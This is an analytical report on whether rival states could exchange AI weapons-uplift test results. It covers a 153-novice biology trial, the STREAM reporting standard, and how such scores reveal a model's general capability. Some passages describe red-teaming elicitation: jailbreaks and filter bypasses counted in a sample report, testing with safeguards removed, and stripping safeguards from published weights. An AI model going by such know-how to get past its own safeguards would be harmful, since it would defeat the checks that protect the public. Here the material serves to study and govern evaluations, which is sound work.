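# What AI weapons-uplift test results reveal about a rival's frontier models

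## Weapons-uplift tests and why rival states might exchange their results

Uplift is how much better a person or group performs a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook. A weapons-uplift test is any test of how much a model helps with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. AI companies run these tests before releasing their strongest models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. The results are used mostly at home, where companies decide what protections a model needs and governments judge how worried they should be.

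The same results could also serve two rival states that had agreed to keep AI models from helping anybody build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping its word. But a government that shares a weapons-uplift score also reveals something about how strong its models are, how its testers work and where the models' protections are weak. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The danger can fall on everyone, as when a published test describes the steps at which a model was most useful to a would-be weapon maker, or only on the state that disclosed the results and so gave away an advantage.

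### How testers measure uplift

The cheapest test is an exam. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test or LAB-Bench in biology, and compare its score with that of human experts or earlier models. An exam takes little time, and anyone who has the questions can run it on a new model the day it appears. But it measures only knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that these question sets cover facts and short tasks in a structured digital setting and leave out the manual skill that laboratory work demands. The sets also don't test how well a person can use the model. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

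In other tests, the model works alone on a whole task. This suits cyber weapons because the entire job happens on computers. Testers might build a simulated company network and instruct the model to break into it. The model needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, reads the outcome and acts again. No human takes part, so testers have to infer the uplift. If the model finishes a job that takes a trained specialist days, an amateur with access to it gains a great deal. If the model completes only part of the job, the uplift depends on whether the amateur could do the rest.

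Only a controlled trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without access to the model, give both groups the same task and compare how many succeed. These trials are slow and expensive, and few exist.

In any test design, the score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' work to bring out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or fine-tuning (further training on a chosen kind of task). A low score after weak elicitation may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's ability. The score also depends on safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. A test with safeguards on measures what help an ordinary user could get, while a test with them off measures the model's underlying ability. That ability matters if somebody steals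 the model, gets past the filters, or works for a government that never switched them on.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran what they describe as the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked through five tasks that together model "reverse genetics", the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless stand-in virus. The participants were novices in laboratory work, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half of them studied a biological subject.

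An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. All participants had already taken a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory of materials that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

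The team had decided in advance to measure how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished to show whether AI helped or hindered them. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

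To get more out of the data, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. The model estimates that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a "typical" task in the workflow by about 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62; the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence), with an 85.5% probability of any positive effect. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that would mean between eight and nine finishers in every hundred instead of six or seven, and about fifteen at the top of that estimate's interval. The team chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to give it less weight than the preregistered result.

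AI helped most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it is significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members were still progressing at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In DNA assembly, the models frequently proposed wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI requested their materials earlier but were no more likely to request the right ones.

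It is unclear how much of this carries over to the models of late 2026. The participants used Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. All are more than a year old and have been superseded. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Removing that safeguard leaves another, refusal training, which is part of the model itself and remains unless someone trains it out.

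Elicitation was also weak, by design, because the trial tested what untrained people can get out of a chatbot. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial does not show what a state laboratory with experienced prompters and a purpose-built scaffold could achieve, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the workflow into separate tasks that participants never had to combine.

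The trial therefore sets only a loose bound on the average help that mid-2025 models gave beginners, and it cannot show that any model released since is safe. Its evidence of a gap between exam scores and practical help has aged better. The same models scored highly on biology question sets, and a government that saw only those scores would have expected more uplift than the trial found in the laboratory. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so a rival relying on the paper to check compliance would have been reading about models at least half a year old.

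Publication required a check for information hazards, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts authorised it after assessing the risks.

### What a ban on AI weapons assistance would ask of a state

The United States and China have no public agreement to exchange weapons-uplift test results. The nearest model is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids its members to develop biological weapons or help other states acquire them. The convention requires each member to enforce the ban at home but has no inspectorate to check compliance.

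An AI version would have to place more demands on private companies. A state would promise that its own agencies will not use models to develop the forbidden weapons, which is easy to write down. It would also have to ensure that companies on its territory do not offer the public a model that gives serious weapons help, and that nobody steals such a model. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights (its trained numerical parameters) can remove its safeguards, so the only safeguard a state can count on is the decision not to publish them. This would be especially contentious between these two governments, because Beijing has been courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

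The agreement would also need a threshold that specifies how much help is too much, for whom, and compared with what. Every capable model helps a little, as a good textbook does, so banning any help would ban all capable models. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. A negotiator could accurately describe the data from their own trial as a failure to find a significant uplift, as an estimated 1.4-fold uplift, or as an uplift that might be as large as 2.6-fold.

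Test results are the natural evidence for such an agreement because it restricts how software behaves. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether a model can explain how to culture a pathogen. With present techniques, reading the training code or the weights cannot show this either, so someone has to run the model and ask it. Developers already produce test results for their own purposes, and a government that asks to see existing documents is demanding less than one that asks to send inspectors. Deciding whether to ask for the documents is easier than deciding how far a rival should believe them or whether a capable model amounts to a breach.

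### Methods, results and access

"Sharing tests" can mean sharing methods, results or access to the model, and these reveal quite different information.

A test's methods are its tasks, criteria for success, comparison group and statistical plan. Hong and colleagues have published theirs, so a laboratory in Beijing could repeat the trial with Chinese models without learning anything new about American ones. Methods do not describe any particular model's strength, but sharing them carries some risk, because detailed advice on elicitation can help the recipient get more out of its own models.

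A test result is a named model's score on a certain date. It means little without the test methods, since a score of 40% on an unknown exam could mean anything. It therefore makes sense for governments to exchange methods first, even if they plan to exchange results later. A full test report, with the model version, settings and scores, reveals much more than the headline number.

Access lets the other side's testers put their own questions to the model. This removes most of the need for trust, because the testers see the answers directly. Access is also the hardest of the three to confine to weapons, because testers who are free to choose their questions can ask about anything. It ranges from supervised queries over a secure connection to possession of the weights, which amounts to giving the model away.

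Allies have done all three. In December 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes (the UK's is now called the AI Security Institute) published a joint evaluation of o1, then OpenAI's newest model. They had tested it before its release for abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development. The model is now outdated, but the evaluation is still a useful example of full sharing. The conditions were easy, because the two countries have exchanged intelligence for decades and the model was American, so any information revealed about it went only from the US to a close ally, with OpenAI's consent. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence of whether two governments that see each other as their main competitor would do the same.

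### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have begun talking about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Roytburg reported a first AI dialogue between the countries in September, and the summit that month produced an agreement to continue it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents.

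Even that modest channel faces problems that an exchange of test results would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is near enough to believe that it can catch up. McGuire was speaking of AI talks in general, but his point applies especially to test scores, which are most valuable to a competitor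 that wants to know how far behind it is.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific public statement about testing in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Best practices are methods, and the reported remarks did not commit either side to sharing its test results or mention access to models.

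The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added warmer language but few specifics. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone for a president who had resisted AI regulation. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, WGCU reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

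Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. That is the closest thing so far to a substantive rule, but its form is not encouraging for verification, which means checking that a state keeps an agreement, using evidence the other side will accept. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it.

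In the same interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Days before the summit, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. An official with this view would obviously find Chinese cyber test results useful and be reluctant to share American ones. Beijing presumably wants American results and is reluctant to share its own.

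The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AI is one of the summit's three main themes, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes the theme as "pioneering innovation" and puts deregulation at the centre of the finance agenda. If the guardrails become at all specific in Miami, this will more likely happen in the leaders' private meeting than in the G20 programme. An exchange of testing methods is the measure for which Bessent has already laid the groundwork.

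## What a test report contains and which parts are sensitive

A test report records the model version, the tasks, the settings, the scores, the comparison groups and the testers' interpretation. AI companies publish these reports inside longer documents called model reports or system cards, and each company decides how much to include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It lists 28 items that a report should contain, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A grader awards each item a full point, half a point or nothing.

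The standard covers question sets, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on trials with human participants, such as the one with 153 novices. They grade how well a test is reported, not how good it is, so a developer that honestly describes a poor test can get full marks.

The list of 28 items was meant for outside reviewers, not a rival government. It lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail from the report if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, receives the detail and vouches for it in the report. The United States and China have no obvious candidate for that role. The list is still useful for thinking about an exchange between them, because it breaks "the results" into pieces that differ greatly in what they reveal.

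### Items that describe the test

The first three items concern the test's purpose. The developer names the attacker it is worried about, the weapon, and the kind of AI help that would matter, and explains what score would show that the model cannot provide that help. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, the attackers are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and a score below 60% rules out the dangerous ability. Without this information, a checker cannot tell whether a low score is reassuring. A competitor learns nothing about the model from this information, only which attacks the other government considers plausible.

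The developer should also include one sample question with a good answer. This is an information hazard for everyone, because a good answer to a question about altering a pathogen is a set of instructions. The sample in the standard blacks out the pathogen, the gene and the procedure, leaving only enough to show how difficult the question is.

Nine more items cover how the testers built and graded the test, including the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, who or what did the grading and how closely the graders agreed. These details can change the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1, using an easy format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio,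 which designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A government with only OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology between the two models.

Most of this, like test methods in general, is safe to share with a rival. An exception is an automatic grader that marks expert-level answers well, because a rival could use it to grade its own model's answers during training.

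The items on comparison groups are similarly harmless. A score of 47% is better than the experts' if they score 30% and worse if they score 62%, so the checker needs the experts' scores, qualifications, time and tools. These details tell a competitor nothing new about the model. Only the experts' identities need protection. In the standard's sample text, five of the fifteen have worked on biological threats for a government or the military, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know who they are.

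### Items that describe the model

The three items on elicitation are the most contested part of the report. The developer first states which version it tested, how that version differs from the public one and whether its safeguards were on. A checker cannot interpret the score without these details. If the developer shares the report before releasing the model, a competitor also learns that the model exists.

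The developer then describes the safeguards and how hard the testers tried to get past them. In the sample text, the testers used 47 jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse) and 39 ways around the content filters, and spent 240 hours developing them. Numbers like these show a checker how much effort went into the tests without revealing the methods to an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave the methods out of the public report on the usual condition that a third party sees them.

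The last elicitation item lists how the testers prompted the model, how many attempts they allowed, what tools and scaffold they gave it, any fine-tuning and the data used for it, and the limits on time and computing. The checker and the competitor both badly want this information. The checker would use it to judge whether a low score reflects weak elicitation, and the competitor would use it to get more out of its own models.

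The report then gives the average score, the best run, the margin of error, the number of runs and the results under altered conditions. The best run matters because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer. In the sample text, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a better scaffold and 63.7% when it also gets more time and the testers keep the best of five answers. If the limit is 60%, the model passes under standard conditions but fails under the strongest elicitation, so a checker who saw only the first figure would be misled. A rival can use the scores to estimate the model's general capability level. The results under altered conditions also show how much each improvement helps. The better scaffold added about 5 points and the extra time and attempts added about 11, so a rival can see where to put its effort even if the report never describes the scaffold.

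The final five items concern interpretation. The developer states its conclusion about the risk, which results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it committed to those criteria beforehand. It also describes disagreements among its staff and says how long they had to consider the results before release. These items help a checker judge whether the testing was serious. A competitor learns little from them beyond an impression of how hurried the developer was.

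For one of the five, the developer must predict how much the model will improve over the next three to six months through better elicitation, and when a model from the same family might reach a danger threshold. In the sample answer, the company expects its next model to arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and perform 1.5 times as well, based on its training progress and planned computing power. This forecast is a useful warning for the public, but it also gives a rival government an outline of the company's development plan. A ban on weapons help applies to models that exist, so a state could omit the forecast from an exchange and the report would lose little of its value as evidence.

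### What developers left out in 2025

Reed and colleagues used the standard to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because few others available were as detailed. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the grades were final. The reports predate the standard, so the companies were not trying to meet it.

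Some of the 28 items are alternatives (a test graded by humans needs no description of an automatic grader), so Reed and colleagues used a total of 23. Together, the reports met 16 of these at least in part, including eight in full, but no single report came close to that total. The best-documented test in the o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 items that applied to it. The best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. A long report can still be incomplete. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Claude report ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on the most serious risks.

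The companies left out different information. Google gave margins of error for its virology score but no expert scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no margins of error. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of its six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison. Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested memory or planning.

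No report met the remaining seven items, which notably included sample questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers withhold elicitation details because they might help attackers or have commercial value. Governments would have the same reasons to withhold them, so a rival that received only what companies already publish would lack the information it most needs to trust a low score. The third omission is easier to fix, because a developer can state in advance what result would count as dangerous without revealing anything secret.

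It is unclear how much reports have improved since. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but graded none from after June 2025. Reports of AI tests in general are often incomplete. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for more than 5,800 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside party reported on the same test, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Most of these tests do not concern weapons, and developers have less reason to be secretive about a mathematics score than about a virology score.

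Reuel and colleagues also found that when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Honest testers can evidently get different results, so an American laboratory's failure to reproduce a Chinese score would be poor evidence of cheating on its own.

### Two schemes for deciding what to share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, sorts the information held by the British and American AI safety institutes into three tiers. The tier depends mainly on whether the information could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked, and whether it includes companies' secrets. Thurnherr weighs these risks against the trust, consensus and skills that sharing could build.

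"No Brainers" can go to the whole network. They include standards for testing, definitions of AI incidents and shared software such as Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing framework. The "Gray Area", which needs case-by-case decisions, includes detailed testing methods, capability forecasts and pre-release test results shared after release. The same results shared before release are "High Trust" information, as are model weights and access to unreleased models. Thurnherr would keep this information from the network because companies might stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets, and because a leak could help commercial or geopolitical competitors. An institute might still share it with a close ally, as the US and UK institutes did when they tested o1 together.

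Thurnherr was writing about a network of partners, where the danger is a leak to an outsider. In an exchange between rivals, the recipient is the competitor, so sharing the information is itself harmful. Items that Thurnherr placed in the middle tier because a leak could do damage, such as elicitation methods and capability forecasts, therefore belong in the most restricted tier. Bessent's offer to exchange "best practices" for testing spans two tiers, because it could include both standards, which would be easy to share, and detailed instructions for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities, which would not.

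The distinction between before and after release is more reliable. Once a model is public, a rival can test it without asking. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had claimed that in coding its model stood between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both newer and stronger than GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights are published, so anybody can also study it with its safeguards removed. The strongest American models' weights are not, so outsiders can test them only with safeguards on. If the two countries exchanged reports with the same contents, Beijing would therefore get safeguards-off results it could not find out for itself, while Washington would learn little new from many of the Chinese ones.

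Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, address rivals directly. They name four risks of cooperation:

- it could advance AI capabilities everywhere;
- it could help the rival catch up or pull ahead;
- it could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure;
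- it could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on testing is harder than cooperation on verification research or on protocols (agreed procedures and best practices). Their main concern is elicitation. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a prompting trick that improved models' performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. Sharing a trick like that gives the recipient a general way to improve its models. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues worry less about jointly written question sets than about joint testing, which may require access to the models. Thurnherr is a co-author, so the two schemes' agreement on elicitation is weaker evidence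 than agreement between independent sources would be.

The ranking has limits as a guide to exchanging results, because its four risks concern joint research and none directly covers a state revealing how strong its own models are by sharing a score with a rival. A score alone does not improve the rival's models or expose a power grid, but it may be what an intelligence service wants most.

Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to assess the benefits of cooperation in each area. The omission matters because verification research is safe partly in that it produces tools rather than facts about models. They say verification confirms an existing claim, while evaluation uncovers new information. Under a ban on weapons help, the claim to confirm would be a test result. Two states could cooperate on verification for years at low risk and still have nothing to verify until one of them tested a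 model and reported the result. Bucknall and colleagues do say the harder areas are worth attempting.

They also describe the Open Skies Treaty, whose approach suits this problem better than a list of permitted topics. Under the treaty, countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the parties agreed on how much detail an observer could see. A test report can also be shared at different levels of detail.

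### One report at five levels of detail

Suppose a state tests an unreleased model on 100 simulated company networks, and an agreement forbids releasing any model that can take over more than 20 of them without human help. Using the state's private scaffold, with safeguards off and one attempt per network, the model takes over 14. These figures are invented.

| What the state shares | What a checker learns | What a competitor learns |
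|---|---|---|
| **Pass or fail:** "pass" | The state claims to comply | The model is under the limit, if the claim is true |
| **Score:** 14 of 100 | The pass was narrow | Roughly how strong the model is at hacking |
| **Score with settings:** 14 with one attempt, 31 with ten, 4 with a public scaffold | The pass depends on allowing one attempt | The private scaffold is worth copying |
| **Full transcripts:** every prompt, command and reply | Whether the failures were genuine | Working attacks and the testers' prompts |
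| **The scaffold:** the software itself | How to repeat the test, given access to the model | A tool for its own models |

A bare "pass" reveals almost nothing sensitive, but it is also almost no evidence of compliance, since a cheating state would report the same thing. From the score, a rival can estimate the model's true success rate. If the 100 networks are a random sample of those the model might face, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 22%, so the true rate could be above the limit.

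The settings matter most to a checker. With ten attempts at each network, the model takes control of 31, and a real attacker would not stop after one attempt. The two states would have to argue about which figure the limit refers to, but that is the right question to argue about. From the settings, the competitor learns that the private scaffold raised the score from 4 to 14, but not how.

Transcripts would show whether the model failed on 86 networks because it lacked the skill or because a tool crashed. They would also contain 14 successful attacks, which are dangerous no matter who has them, and enough of the testers' prompts for a competitor to learn part of how they got the model to perform.

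A checker without access to the model would learn little from the scaffold, while the competitor could connect its own model to it the same day. Both states could avoid this by testing with a public scaffold, such as one built on Inspect. But then the report would have shown 4 networks instead of 14, and the state would still have had the better scaffold for its own use.

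## How scores reveal a rival's general capability level

A rival that learns that a model took over 14 of 100 simulated networks can also guess at the model's abilities outside hacking. Models that do well at one kind of difficult task usually do well at others, because more computing power, more data and better training methods improve most abilities at once. A weapons-uplift score is therefore indirect evidence of a model's general capability level, which is its overall strength across many kinds of task. Researchers estimate that level by combining the results of many tests. How strong this evidence is depends on how closely weapons-uplift scores correlate with general capability.

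### How closely weapons scores follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the most direct measurement in *Safetywashing*, which examined whether popular AI safety tests measure safety or just how capable a model is. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into one weighted sum, with the weights chosen to make the models differ as much as possible (the first principal component). This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores, so they used it as each model's general capability score and compared it with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

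The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. Ren and colleagues report these figures as negative because they score a model higher the less it knows. As a reference point, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing.

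The weapons scores were just as closely correlated with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Among the 21 models for which Ren and colleagues had figures, the correlations were 0.911, 0.830 and 0.857. This would interest Washington, which restricts China's access to advanced chips, because a Chinese laboratory's biology score would give some indication of how much computing power the laboratory had obtained.

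All these models are obsolete, and they ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Almost any test will rank such different models in the same order. Later work finds the same pattern in ordinary tests of newer models, though not always as strongly. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared eight tests in pairs and found that all 28 correlations were positive. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten tests and attributed 75% of the variation to a single factor. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects test results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and 0.68 when the tests came from different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

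Epoch also combines the tests into a general index. The median correlation between a single test and that index is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, but the median is somewhat inflated because the index is made of those same tests. Epoch cautions that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years produces high correlations. This caution applies to Ren and colleagues' figures too.

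Recent evidence on biology is more limited. *FUSE* (2026) covers chemical and biological tests of 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months. Knowledge scores rose within every family, but the models' defences against misuse did not improve correspondingly, and the severity of their harmful answers stayed within an 8.6-point band. A rise within each family is weaker evidence than a correlation with a general index, but it suggests that a knowledge score roughly indicates a model's generation, while a safeguard score shows much less. Ren and colleagues similarly found a correlation of only −0.28 to −0.43 between jailbreak resistance and general capability, so stronger models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

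### What one score is worth to an observer

Suppose an observer believes that a rival's unreleased model is about as capable as the observer's own best model of six months ago, give or take four months. (The four months are one standard deviation, so the observer thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the true lag is between two and ten months.) The rival then reports a hacking score, and hacking scores have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the share of the uncertainty that remains is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation:

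√(1 − 0.9²) = √0.19 ≈ 0.44

The observer's margin shrinks by 56%, from four months to about 1.7. If the score is one standard deviation better than the observer expected, the estimate also shifts by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 months, so the rival appears to be 2.4 months behind instead of six.

Information theory measures this gain in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a bell curve, gaining one bit halves the spread. The formula is −½ log₂(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives about 1.2 bits. The table applies this formula to the correlations above, treating rank correlations as ordinary ones, which is a close approximation.

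| Correlation | Where it comes from | Uncertainty left | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Epoch's general index and a typical test in it | 44% | 1.2 bits |
| 0.875 | General capability and biology questions, 2024 | 48% | 1.0 bits |
| 0.811 | General capability and chemistry questions, 2024 | 59% | 0.8 bits |
| 0.73 | Two ordinary tests, Epoch's median | 68% | 0.5 bits |

A pass or fail result gives an observer at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only if the observer thought both outcomes equally likely. An observer who was already 90% sure of a pass gains less than half a bit on average. Some of that information concerns only hacking. With even odds and a correlation of 0.9 between the score and general capability, a pass or fail result provides about 0.55 bits about general capability, a little under half of what the exact score provides.

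For the United States and China, 1.2 bits is probably too high, because a government that follows its rival closely already knows roughly where the rival's best model stands and so learns less from a score. The 0.9 correlation is across a wide range of models. If the government's uncertainty is half as wide as the spread of those models, the effective correlation drops to about 0.72. The score then leaves 70% of the uncertainty and provides about half a bit.

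Several scores reveal more than one, up to a point. A second test with the same correlation and independent errors would reduce the remaining uncertainty from 44% to 32%. But if both tests involve hacking, their errors are not independent. A model trained especially hard to hack will do well on both, so both scores will overstate its general capability.

### How governments already rank each other's models

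The US government already tries to work out a rival's position from test results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI also lists "the state of international AI competition" among the things it must assess.

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams that people take. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model completes the task is

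p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI takes a large table of results and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. It converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The method can place a model that has taken only some of the tests, which also makes it useful for interpreting the few scores a rival might hand over.

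In May, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The gap means GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro completed a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would complete it about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

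DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, weighted five fields equally (cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and included two tests it considered uncontaminated, meaning the model had not seen the tasks in training. An honest government that shared only the results of its developer's favourite tests would therefore have led its rival to underestimate the lag by about six months.

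In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a simpler method, comparing each Chinese model with the older American models that scored about the same. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before. On a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

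That range understates DeepSeek's lag on the simulated network. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking in its time, so V4 Pro trailed the best models by more than seven months. UK AISI gives these network results less weight because it has few such networks.

For these two models there are now both cyber and overall results, which makes it possible to check how well one predicts the other.

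| Chinese model | Cyber ability similar to | Overall ability similar to |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.5, 5 months older (UK AISI, short tasks) | GPT-5, 8 months older (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, 4 months older (UK AISI, short tasks, and CAISI) | GPT-5.2, 6 months older (CAISI) |

In both cases, an observer with only the cyber result would have judged the Chinese model to be two or three months closer to the American frontier than it was overall. That error is a little larger than the 1.7 months of uncertainty left in the worked example. Two models are a small sample, and the DeepSeek comparison mixes two institutes' methods. Still, an estimate with an error of this size is useful when the lag itself is six or eight months.

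GLM-5.2's hacking score improves an intelligence analyst's estimate of the model's general capability. It does not show whether the model can help with virology, and for readers with that question, UK AISI correctly cautioned that its cyber results allow no inferences about other capabilities.

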